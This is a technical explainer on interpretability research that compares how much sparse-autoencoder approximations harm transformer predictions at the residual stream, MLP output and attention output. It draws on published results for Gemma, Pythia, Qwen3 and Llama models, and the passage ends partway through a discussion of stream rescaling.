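# Why approximating activations harms a transformer more at some locations than at others, and how to compare locations fairly

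## The three locations and what it means to replace an activation

Activations are the vectors a language model computes as it turns input text into a prediction of the next word. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, often replace these vectors with approximations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. People can often interpret the dictionary entries but rarely the raw vector. To check how much the approximation loses, researchers substitute it for the original activation, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

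Replacing a model's activations with approximations harms it more at some locations than at others. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google DeepMind. Replacing the residual stream, the model's running total, consistently harmed the model more than replacing the output of a single component, although the approximations were about equally accurate by the standard measure. The explanation starts with how a transformer, the network design behind these models, adds up its intermediate results.

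### One layer as two additions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model has 42 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack as repeated addition. Each token has one running vector, the residual stream, which at any depth is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added.

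A layer makes two additions. The attention sublayer goes first and brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, an ordinary feed-forward network) goes second and works on each token separately. Write $r$ for the stream at one token as it enters the layer:

$$r_{\text{mid}} = r + a, \qquad a = \text{Attn}(\text{norm}(r))$$

$$r_{\text{out}} = r_{\text{mid}} + m, \qquad m = \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(r_{\text{mid}}))$$

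The vector $a$ is the attention output and $m$ is the MLP output. (Attention also takes in the streams of earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out.) The function "norm" rescales its input to a standard length. In the common version, RMSNorm, the formula that *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives for a vector $x$ with $d$ entries is

$$\text{norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}\sqrt{d},$$

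where $\gamma$ is a learned vector that multiplies the result entry by entry. Doubling $x$ leaves the output exactly as it was.

Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of vectors derived from that token and the ones before it. The model concatenates the heads' results into one vector $z$, then multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$ to get $a = W_O z$, a vector of the stream's length.

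Gemma 2 departs from these equations in one respect. As Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) explains, the model normalises the output of each sublayer as well as its input, in order to stabilise training:

$$a = \text{norm}(W_O z), \qquad m = \text{norm}(\text{MLP}(\text{norm}(r_{\text{mid}})))$$

Gemma 3 keeps this arrangement, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that Gemma 1 normalised only the inputs. Google DeepMind calls the extra step "post-norm", a term also used for a different step in the original 2017 transformer. That transformer normalised the sum $r + a$, which rescaled the stream itself, whereas Gemma rescales only $a$ before adding it to the stream.

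### Where researchers read the activations

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three locations in each layer. For the residual stream, they used $r_{\text{out}}$, the stream after the model adds the MLP's output. For the MLP, they used $m$ after its normalisation, the exact vector the model adds to the stream. For attention, they used $z$, the concatenated head results before the output matrix and the normalisation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used the same three locations in Gemma 3.

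*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the attention output after $W_O$ for its SAEs for Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba. Its table comparing public SAE collections gives these SAEs and the Gemma suites the same letter, A, for "attention output", even though the locations differ. The MLP label is also ambiguous. The abstract mentions MLP outputs, but the list of training locations has "post-MLP residual", which is almost the phrase that Lieberum and colleagues use for the residual stream. Anyone matching the two collections by name alone could compare $m$ with $r_{\text{out}}$.

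Before the Gemma suites, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on $z$ in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They expected to find the same features on both sides of $W_O$, since one vector is a linear function of the other. They chose $z$ because each stretch of it belongs to one head, so they could tell which heads a dictionary entry came from. It is reasonable to expect the same features on both sides, but the size of the error can still differ in at least three ways.

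The stream and $z$ can have different numbers of entries. In Gemma 2 9B, $z$ has 4,096 entries (16 heads with 256 each) and the stream has 3,584. Google's *Gemma explained* lists these dimensions for the output matrix, which maps $z$ to the stream and must therefore send at least 512 independent directions to zero. An SAE error along one of those directions counts as an error in $z$ but doesn't affect the rest of the model. In the 2B model, $z$ is smaller than the stream, with 2,048 entries compared to 2,304.

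$W_O$ also stretches some directions more than others. Suppose $z$ had only two entries, equally variable, and $W_O$ multiplied the first by 10 and the second by 0.1. An approximation that reproduced the first entry exactly and dropped the second would miss half of the variance in $z$, but only about 0.01% of the variance in $W_O z$.

Gemma applies an extra normalisation after $z$, which removes any overall scaling. If an approximation returned $0.8z$ for every token, its error would be a fifth of the vector's length, but the Gemma model would behave exactly as before. In a Qwen model, which lacks this normalisation, the same approximation would reduce what attention adds to the stream by a fifth. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) lists this second normalisation among the features that distinguish Gemma 2's attention block from those of Llama and Qwen.

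This changes the accuracy score that researchers report for an approximation and the target that an SAE is trained to reconstruct, but not the damage that a given approximation does. Replacing $z$ with $\hat z$ has the same effect on the model as replacing $W_O z$ with $W_O \hat z$.

### Sparse autoencoders and splicing

An SAE consists of two steps. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

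The encoder turns $x$ into a list $f(x)$ of $M$ non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a fixed vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and $M$ is the width of the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros. In the Gemma and Qwen3 suites it is JumpReLU, which keeps a number if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

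L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active latents, and the penalty's weight sets the balance between the two. A higher L0 gives a better reconstruction but a description that is harder to read, so Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs with different penalties at each location and plotted accuracy against L0. A comparison between locations has to hold L0 fixed, and preferably the width as well.

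Dictionaries with the same number of latents can differ in width relative to the activations they reconstruct. A dictionary of 16,384 latents is 8 times as wide as $z$ in Gemma 2 2B and about 7 times as wide as the stream. In the 9B model, it is 4 times as wide as $z$ and about 4.6 times as wide as the stream. In both Gemma suites, the widest dictionaries, with about a million latents, exist only for the residual stream, so they can't be compared with equally wide ones at the other two locations. Before training, Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations at a location by a constant so that their mean squared length was one. Raw lengths vary by orders of magnitude, so without this step the same penalty would have had a different effect at each location.

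Splicing is the replacement itself. The model runs normally up to the chosen location. There the SAE computes $\hat x$ from $x$ at each token, $\hat x$ takes the place of $x$, and the remaining layers run on the substitute. With $\hat m$ for the reconstructed MLP output, and no change anywhere else, the stream that leaves the layer is

$$r_{\text{mid}} + \hat m \quad \text{after splicing at the MLP output,}$$

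$$\hat r_{\text{out}} \quad \text{after splicing at the residual stream.}$$

Splicing the SAE in at the MLP output keeps $r_{\text{mid}}$ intact, while splicing it in at the residual stream puts the whole sum, including every contribution from earlier layers, through the SAE.

This procedure does not require an SAE. The same question arises for low-rank projections, which keep only the part of each activation that lies along a few chosen directions, and for transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input.

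### Measuring the error and measuring the damage

The standard measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It compares the SAE with the laziest possible approximation, which returns the average activation $\mu$ for every token:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always outputting $\mu$ scores 1. He and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is $1 - \text{FVU}$.

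Suppose four tokens have the activations $(4,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,3)$ and $(2,-1)$. Their average is $(2,1)$, and each activation is at a squared distance of 4 from it. If an SAE returns $(3,1)$ for the first token, $(2,2)$ for the third, and the exact activations for the other two, the squared errors are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so the FVU is $0.5/4 = 0.125$.

Multiplying every activation and reconstruction in the example by 10 makes the errors ten times as long, but the FVU is still 0.125. Adding 100 to the first entry of every activation and reconstruction makes the activations much larger than the errors, and the FVU again doesn't change. This is because the FVU measures error relative to the spread of the activations at that one location. It also doesn't involve any part of the model beyond that location, so an error that has no effect on later layers counts as much as one of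 the same size that ruins the prediction.

Delta loss measures the damage. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over a text, this is the cross-entropy loss, in units called nats. Writing $p$ for the original model's probabilities, $q$ for the spliced model's, and $t$ for the actual next token,

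$$\Delta L = \mathbb{E}\,[-\ln q(t)] - \mathbb{E}\,[-\ln p(t)].$$

Suppose a text has two positions, and the original model gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Its losses are 0.693 and 0.223, which average 0.458. After splicing, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.7, and the losses are 0.916 and 0.357, which average 0.636. Delta loss is therefore 0.178 nats, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens has dropped by about 16 percent. Lieberum and colleagues, who treat delta loss as their main measure and FVU as a secondary one, averaged over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Other researchers report "loss recovered", which is one minus the ratio of delta loss to the rise in loss from setting the activation to zero, expressed as a percentage. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent.

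Delta loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually followed, so gains at some positions can hide losses at others. If splicing lowered that probability from 0.5 to 0.4 at one position and raised it from 0.4 to 0.5 at another, delta loss would be zero, though both predictions had changed. Delta loss can even be negative. When Lieberum and colleagues spliced SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B into its chat version, the loss on user prompts sometimes fell. They attribute this to chat training, which teaches a model to write replies but not to predict what users type, leaving room for an accidental improvement.

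The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this problem by comparing the two models' full sets of probabilities:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and researchers average the result over positions. The KL divergence at a position is zero only if the two models agree completely there, and otherwise positive. In the example where delta loss cancelled out, which has a vocabulary of two tokens, it is about 0.02 at each position.

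If the next tokens came from the original model's own predictions instead of from human text, the expected delta loss would equal the KL divergence. On real text they differ, because delta loss falls when the spliced model predicts the next token better than the original did, while any departure from the original's predictions increases the KL divergence. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their SAEs to reduce the KL divergence together with the squared error, which favours using an SAE's limited number of latents for whatever the rest of the model depends on. An SAE trained this way can do less damage than an ordinary one with the same FVU, so a fair comparison between locations also has to use SAEs trained on the same objective.

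## Similar reconstruction error, different damage: the measurements

Lieberum and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream at roughly equal FVU. A difference in training objective can't explain this gap, because they trained all their main SAEs on the same one. Their averages exclude padding and the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Their main plot covers layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, both near the middle, and an appendix has the full results.

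McDougall and colleagues ran the same test on Gemma 3 and report the same pattern in one sentence. The accompanying plot covers only residual-stream SAEs in the 1B model. Their report confirms the direction of the difference in a newer model family, but not its size.

These averages depend on the text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the squared error was close to zero on the first few tokens and then rose quickly. At the attention output it was nearly flat after about 100 tokens, while at the MLP output it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. A test on very short texts could therefore rank the locations differently by accuracy. Delta loss was lowest on mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings.

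### Losses in Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B

The most detailed public numbers predate Gemma Scope. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced an SAE that computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. They tested it at four layers of Gemma-7B, a first-generation Gemma model, on more than a million held-out tokens. They took attention activations at $z$, before the output matrix, and used 131,072 latents in every Gated SAE for this model.

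Gemma-7B's loss on this text is 2.5426 nats without splicing. At layer 20, splicing raises it to 2.7775 at the residual stream (L0 29.3), 2.5583 at the MLP output (L0 32.7) and 2.5453 at the attention output (L0 39.7). The table gives the delta losses for layer 20 and the other three layers, using SAEs with similar L0 within each layer.

| Layer | Residual stream: delta loss (L0) | MLP output: delta loss (L0) | Attention output: delta loss (L0) |
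|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.031 (45.9) | 0.025 (45.2) | 0.021 (38.7) |
| 13 | 0.106 (31.8) | 0.011 (36.0) | 0.005 (28.1) |
| 20 | 0.235 (29.3) | 0.016 (32.7) | 0.003 (39.7) |
| 27 | 1.461 (25.9) | 0.832 (27.3) | −0.023 (26.2) |

At layer 20, the residual-stream SAE does about 15 times as much damage as the MLP SAE and almost 90 times as much as the attention SAE. The geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct tokens falls by about 21 percent with the residual-stream SAE, 1.6 percent with the MLP SAE and 0.3 percent with the attention SAE.

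The small differences in L0 can't explain this. A residual-stream SAE at the same layer with 212 active latents raises the loss by 0.060 nats, while an attention SAE with only 2.1 raises it by 0.011. Even setting the whole MLP output to zero raises the loss less (by 0.146 nats) than the residual-stream SAE in the table does.

The type of SAE doesn't explain the difference between locations either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained conventional SAEs, with 50 percent more latents to equalize training compute. At layer 20, these increased the model's loss by 0.486 nats at the residual stream (L0 27.8), 0.023 at the MLP output (L0 31.4) and 0.004 at the attention output (L0 32.6). Gated SAEs did half as much damage at the residual stream, but the order of the three locations was the same.

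The gap varies a lot with depth. At layer 6 the three delta losses are close together, but by layer 13 the residual stream's is about ten times the MLP output's. The gap is not always this small in early layers. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, Gated SAEs at layer 4 increase the loss by 0.070 nats at the residual stream (L0 49.0), 0.008 at the MLP output (L0 28.6) and 0.005 at the attention output (L0 38.2). At layer 16, with 131,072 latents at each location, the increases are 0.190 (L0 46.2), 0.009 (L0 38.3) and 0.004 (L0 39.1).

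The layer 27 numbers deserve little weight. Only about 5 percent of the MLP SAE's latents and about a third of the residual-stream SAE's ever became active. At the attention output, splicing in the SAE improved the model's predictions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that replacing the attention output with its average also lowered the loss, and that their text differed from Gemma's own training data. One conventional SAE had an L0 that rounds to zero, so it returned nearly the same vector for every token, yet it lowered the loss by 0.114 nats. A negative delta loss of this kind doesn't measure how faithful the reconstruction is.

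Very small delta losses are also unreliable for ranking individual SAEs. At layer 13, an attention SAE with an L0 of 13.2 has a delta loss of 0.003 nats and one with an L0 of 28.1 has a delta loss of 0.005, although more active latents should lower it. Chance variation in training can produce differences of a few thousandths of a nat, but the gap between the residual stream and the other locations at layers 13 and 20 is far too large to explain this way.

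Gemma-7B normalises only the inputs of its sublayers, so the gap doesn't depend on the extra output normalisation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. These tables compare damage at similar L0 but don't report FVU, and SAEs with the same L0 at two locations could differ greatly in accuracy. The evidence that accuracy is also similar comes from Gemma Scope, which used a different model.

### How equal the reconstruction errors really are

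Roughly equal FVU is weaker evidence of similar reconstruction quality than it seems, because FVU weights each direction by its variance. If activations vary much more along one direction than along thousands of others, an SAE can get an almost perfect score by reconstructing that one direction accurately.

This happens in practice. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens. As Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the residual stream's variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along its first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. They call the variance in all other directions "content variance" and split the FVU accordingly:

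$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Here $w_1$ is the first principal component's share of the variance. The SAEs reproduced that component almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero and the FVU is about $(1-w_1)$ times the content FVU. With $w_1 = 0.9$, an SAE that misses 30 percent of the content variance has an FVU of 0.03. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the content variance.

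The two scores can produce opposite rankings. On the same model, Delisle and Tan tried whitening, which rescales the activations before they enter the SAE so that all directions have similar variance. Compared with the standard SAE, this lowered the content error by 39.4 percent but made the total error 2.4 times as large.

How much this undermines the comparisons between locations depends on the collection of dictionaries. Delisle and Tan also tested released dictionaries on held-out text and divided content FVU by total FVU. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, which makes the effect negligible there, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. If the three locations in Gemma 3 have similar FVUs but only the residual stream has such a dominant direction, the residual-stream SAEs miss about twice as large a share of the content as the others do. If damage is proportional to the squared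 error, that would explain at most a twofold difference in damage, and the gap in Gemma-7B at layer 20 is fifteenfold.

A more accurate reconstruction can also do more damage than a less accurate one at the same location. *ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs only on what remains of an activation after subtracting the linearly predictable part. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the original variance than ordinary SAEs, but the model predicted text better with them when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

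### Different orders in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1

Two collections of SAEs don't fit the Gemma pattern. He, Wang and colleagues spliced SAEs into each layer of Qwen3-1.7B and found that those at the attention output did worst on delta loss, while those at the residual stream and the MLP output tended to do better. The order was the same in Qwen3-4B. There, the residual-stream and attention SAEs had high explained variance, and the MLP SAEs in the middle layers had notably less. The attention SAEs therefore reconstructed activations accurately but recovered the model's performance poorly, much as the residual-stream SAEs do in Gemma. He, Wang and colleagues show the results by location only in plots, so we can't compare them exactly with the fifteenfold gap in Gemma-7B.

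He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual stream and MLP outputs hold the meaning of the text more directly, while attention outputs depend more on relations between tokens. Errors in attention outputs would then affect the rest of the model more. They didn't test this explanation.

This explanation has two problems. First, attention carries information between tokens in every transformer, so attention errors should also be the most harmful in Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B, but they are the least harmful there. Second, the residual stream contains everything that attention has added to it, including the relations between tokens. If that information is especially fragile, an SAE that reconstructs the whole stream could damage it too.

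A simpler possible explanation is that the attention SAEs were poorly trained. At the attention output, the dictionaries with 65,000 latents recovered performance less reliably than those with 16,000 at the same L0. Wider dictionaries usually do better, as Lieberum and colleagues found at the residual stream. At layer 2, the wider attention SAEs also had unusually low explained variance. He, Wang and colleagues attribute these problems to wide dictionaries splitting stable features into less consistent pieces. A few bad layers can make the average over all layers much worse, but they would not explain a difference that appears in most layers.

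The metric might differ. He, Wang and colleagues call it "delta LM loss" but give no formula, describing it only as the extent to which the model's original performance can be recovered. If they plotted a normalised score such as loss recovered, there might be no conflict. In Gemma-7B at layer 20, the residual-stream SAE does by far the most damage but recovers 98.6 percent of the loss, compared with 89.2 percent for the MLP SAE and 91.0 percent for the attention SAE.

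If the metric is ordinary delta loss, differences in the set-up might matter:

- **Reading point.** He, Wang and colleagues read attention after the output matrix $W_O$, whereas the Gemma and Pythia SAEs read it before. This should favour the Qwen3 attention SAEs, because they minimise the error in the vector that the model actually adds to the stream. It is therefore an unlikely cause of their poor results.
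- **L0.** The Qwen3 SAEs have a target L0 of 80 or 160, well above most of those in the table. In Gemma-7B, however, a higher L0 doesn't change the order. At layer 20, delta loss is 0.071 at the residual stream (L0 123), 0.010 at the MLP output (L0 111) and 0.002 at the attention output (L0 89).
- **Training data.** He, Wang and colleagues trained and tested on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, while Lieberum and colleagues used text from the same distribution as the first Gemma generation's training data. The negative delta losses at layer 27 of Gemma-7B show how a mismatch between the text and the model's own training data can distort the comparison at one location and not the others.
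- **Instruction tuning.** The Qwen3 models had further training to follow users' requests, so web pages are not what they are tuned to predict. An error that happens to push such a model back towards ordinary web text can lower its loss. KL divergence would count that change as damage, which makes it the better measure here.

The last two causes are more plausible, but neither has been tested directly. Splicing the same SAEs into Qwen3 and measuring the KL divergence at each location would separate a real difference between the models from an effect of the text.

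For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 sparse networks on Llama-3.1-8B: SAEs at the three locations, plus transcoders, at all 32 layers. They report that residual-stream SAEs "generally outperform" those at other positions on L0, explained variance and delta loss. Taken literally, this reverses the Gemma result. As with Qwen3, the values by location are only in a figure.

The paper's text gives one delta loss, for the wider residual-stream SAE at layer 15. Splicing in this SAE, which has about 128,000 latents and an L0 of around 50, raises the base model's loss by 0.162 nats. In Gemma-7B at layer 20, the residual-stream SAEs raise the loss by 0.235 nats at an L0 of 29 and by 0.119 at an L0 of 67, so the Llama SAE does a similar amount of damage. The residual stream would do the least damage at layer 15 only if the MLP and attention SAEs each raised the loss by more than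 0.162 nats, which is about ten times the increase from the MLP SAE in Gemma-7B. That is possible, but the paper's claim is qualified by "generally", so layer 15 may be an exception.

The same SAE raised the loss by only 0.090 nats in the instruction-tuned version of Llama, on a set of chats. He, Shu and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the SAE fits the tuned model better, since loss on the chats may be less sensitive to its errors. Changing the model and text nearly halved delta loss at this location, so a similar change could also reorder locations with similar delta losses, though probably not locations whose delta losses differ fifteenfold.

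Their explained variance is not the complement of FVU either. They divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation and not by its squared distance from the average:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

The four tokens from earlier, $(4,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,3)$ and $(2,-1)$, have an average squared distance of 4 from their mean, so an average squared error of 0.5 gives an FVU of 0.125. Their average squared length is 9, so dividing the error by that instead gives 0.056. After adding 100 to the first entry of every activation and reconstruction, the FVU is still 0.125, but the second ratio drops to about 0.00005. A location with a large average activation therefore gets a good score on the second ratio even if the SAE captures little of what differs between tokens.

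He, Shu and colleagues conjecture that SAEs do better on the residual stream because several layers can build up one feature together. Each sublayer's output would then contain only a small fraction of the feature, which an SAE trained there would have trouble distinguishing from noise. This could explain why SAEs reconstruct MLP and attention outputs less accurately. It doesn't by itself explain why those reconstructions do more damage, because an SAE that loses a small fraction of a feature at one layer leaves the other layers' contributions in place.

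There is therefore strong evidence that approximating the residual stream does the most damage in three generations of Gemma and in Pythia-2.8B. This evidence includes exact losses for two of these models. The order may not be the same in Qwen3 or Llama 3.1.

### Damage as a product of three factors

Whatever the order in a given model, it is possible to write the damage at any location as a product of three numbers. Let $V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2$ be the variance of the activation, the denominator of the FVU. The mean squared error is then $\text{FVU} \times V$. Define the sensitivity $S$ as the damage per unit of squared error:

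$$S = \frac{\Delta L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}$$

It follows that

$$\Delta L = \text{FVU} \times V \times S.$$

The equation holds for any SAE with a non-zero error at any location. No experiment could contradict it, because the definition of $S$ already contains the damage. It is useful because it separates three possible reasons for a difference in damage: a larger relative error, a larger activation, or a later computation that reacts more strongly to an error of the same size.

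Suppose SAEs at two locations both have an FVU of 0.2, but the delta loss is 0.2 nats at the first and 0.008 at the second. If the activation variances are 100 and 4, the mean squared errors are 20 and 0.8, and the sensitivity at both locations is 0.01 nats per unit of squared error. The 25-fold difference in damage then comes entirely from the difference in variance. If both variances are instead 100, both mean squared errors are 20, the sensitivities are 0.01 and 0.0004, and the whole difference comes from sensitivity. We can't tell these cases apart from FVU and delta loss alone, because both are the same in each case.

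If the SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B have equal FVU at the residual stream and the MLP output, then $V \times S$ is about 15 times as large at the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that the reason is size, since a sublayer's output is typically a small part of the stream. The Gemma results leave this open, because testing it also requires the variances.

The variances have to be those of the original activations, because the rescaling that Lieberum and colleagues applied for training removes the difference in size that $V$ is meant to capture. All three factors also have to refer to the same vector, because both $V$ and FVU for attention change between $z$ and $W_O z$.

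The variance and the FVU also have to be computed over the same tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position of each text reduced the first principal component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent. Combining a variance that includes that position with an FVU that excludes it would give a meaningless sensitivity.

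## Size and bypass: why errors in the residual stream cost more

In a footnote, Lieberum and colleagues explain why they think errors in the residual stream harm Gemma 2 the most. Earlier layers can influence later ones only through the stream. A single MLP or attention sublayer adds a vector that is "typically only a small fraction of the residual", so a large relative error in that vector is a small relative error in the stream. An equally large relative error in the stream itself reaches the later layers at full size.

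By construction, later layers in a standard transformer depend only on the residual stream. We would have to measure the fraction to know how small it is, and Lieberum and colleagues don't report a figure.

### One damage function for two locations

Suppose an SAE at the MLP output returns $\hat m = m - e$, so that $e$ is its reconstruction error. The stream that leaves the layer is then

$$r_{\text{mid}} + \hat m = r_{\text{mid}} + m - e = r_{\text{out}} - e.$$

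An SAE on the residual stream that made the same error $e$ would also produce $r_{\text{out}} - e$. The rest of the model takes only this vector as input, so its predictions would be identical in both cases. We write $D(e)$ for the rise in loss from subtracting $e$ from $r_{\text{out}}$ at each token. $D$ gives the damage at both locations for errors of any size. This also holds for Gemma 2, because its MLP SAEs reconstruct $m$ after the extra normalisation.

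The SAEs differ in the size of their errors, because at equal FVU the mean squared error is proportional to the variance. In the earlier example with equal sensitivities, variances of 100 and 4 gave squared errors of 20 and 0.8, and therefore a 25-fold difference in damage. If those are the variances of the stream and the MLP output, the stream SAE would need an FVU of 0.008 instead of 0.2 to do as little damage as the MLP SAE. Even an MLP "SAE" that returned the average output for every token would have a squared error of only 4, the same as a stream SAE with an FVU of 0.04.

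The factor $S$, the damage per unit of squared error, can still differ between the two locations, because errors of equal size can do unequal damage if they point in different directions. The difference can't come from later layers being less sensitive to MLP errors, since the same error affects those layers identically whether it arose in the MLP or in the stream.

Relative error matters here because each later sublayer normalises the stream before using it. If the activations in the example average zero, the stream has a typical length of 10, and the errors have typical lengths of about 4.5 and 0.9. The next sublayer's input is off by roughly 45 percent of its length in the first case and 9 percent in the second. Making both the stream and the error ten times longer would not change that input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the stream's magnitude as "close to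 free in the forward direction" for this reason.

### Attention errors take a longer route

An error in $z$, the concatenated head results, first passes through the output matrix $W_O$ and, in Gemma 2, through a normalisation. Call the resulting error in the attention output $e_a$. The layer's own MLP then receives $r_{\text{mid}} - e_a$ and computes a different output from the one it would have computed otherwise. The stream leaving the layer is

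$$r_{\text{out}} - e_a - \big[\text{MLP}(\text{norm}(r_{\text{mid}})) - \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(r_{\text{mid}} - e_a))\big],$$

where Gemma 2 would also normalise each MLP term.

Suppose the error in $z$ has a length of 2, $W_O$ shrinks it to 1, and the bracket has a length of 0.5. The squared error in the outgoing stream is 1.25 if the bracket is at right angles to $e_a$, 2.25 if it points the same way, and 0.25 if it points the opposite way. The MLP can amplify an attention error or cancel part of it, and the FVU at $z$ doesn't measure this effect or the earlier effect of $W_O$.

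The attention output shares a damage function with $r_{\text{mid}}$, the stream between the two sublayers, but Lieberum and colleagues trained no SAEs on $r_{\text{mid}}$. So of their three locations, only the MLP output and the residual stream allow the exact comparison.

### How large one sublayer's output is

In the simplest model of the stream, every sublayer adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to everything already there. Squared lengths then add up, so ignoring the embedding, the stream's squared length after $n$ sublayers is $n$ times that of one output. In real models, the stream can grow faster. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that outputs tend to align with the stream, since each layer computes its output from it. Growth would stop only if outputs systematically opposed the stream.

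Gemma-7B has made 14 additions by the end of layer 6 (counting from zero), 28 by the end of layer 13 and 42 by the end of layer 20. At these layers the residual-stream SAEs did about 1.2, 10 and 15 times as much damage as the MLP SAEs. The ratio grows with depth, as it should if the size argument is right, but it is well below $n$ at all three layers, possibly because later sublayers write longer vectors. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) argues that deeper layers have to do this to keep their influence on a growing stream.

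In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how far later sublayers in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B compensate for the growing residual stream by writing longer vectors. Before training, all sublayers write vectors of the same expected length, because they all receive normalised inputs. Training can lengthen the later sublayers' outputs by increasing those sublayers' weights, but most developers use weight decay, which discourages this by penalising large weights. On ten mathematics problems, the stream grew rapidly with depth and the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the outputs stayed about the same size through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle (most of all for attention), and rose again in the last few layers.

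We can roughly estimate the size ratio for three other models from their growth rates. Suppose the stream's length grows by a factor $g$ in one layer, and the attention and MLP outputs are equally long and at right angles to the stream and to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, each output has $(g^2-1)/2$ times the squared length of the incoming stream. The outgoing stream's squared length is then $2g^2/(g^2-1)$ times that of the MLP output. The table shows the results of this formula for the per-layer growth factors in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026).

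| Model | Growth in stream length per layer | Estimated squared length of the stream relative to one sublayer output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.111 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.077 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.326 | 4.6 |

The Gemma estimate is close to the fifteenfold gap in damage at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, which is encouraging for the size argument. But the estimate comes from a different model, and some of the agreement is probably luck. Sublayer outputs aren't at right angles to the stream. Csordás and colleagues found that they partly oppose it in much of the first half of Llama, so a sublayer can write a long vector without lengthening the stream. Squared length also differs from variance because it includes the average activation, which an SAE can reproduce with its bias alone.

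The low Qwen estimate might help explain why the Qwen3 SAEs didn't show Gemma's order. If the stream is only a few times larger than a sublayer's output, moderate differences in SAE quality could reorder the locations. However, the growth factor of 1.326 per layer can't describe the whole model, because *Intrinsic Structure* puts the total growth over the layers it covers at 4.4, which that factor would reach in about five layers. The SAE results are also from the 1.7B and 4B models.

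The ratio also varies between tokens, which an average doesn't show. A sublayer receives a normalised input, so its output can't adjust to the stream's length at a particular token. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* notes that the output can therefore match the stream's length only on average, and will be too large where the stream is unusually short. At those tokens, an MLP error with the same FVU is larger relative to the stream.

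Some newer designs limit the stream's growth, which changes what a size comparison means. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the stream by the square root of the number of sublayers so far. Writing $y_n$ for the rescaled stream and $h_n$ for the $n$th sublayer's output, this amounts to

$$y_n = \sqrt{\tfrac{n-1}{n}}\;y_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,h_n.$$

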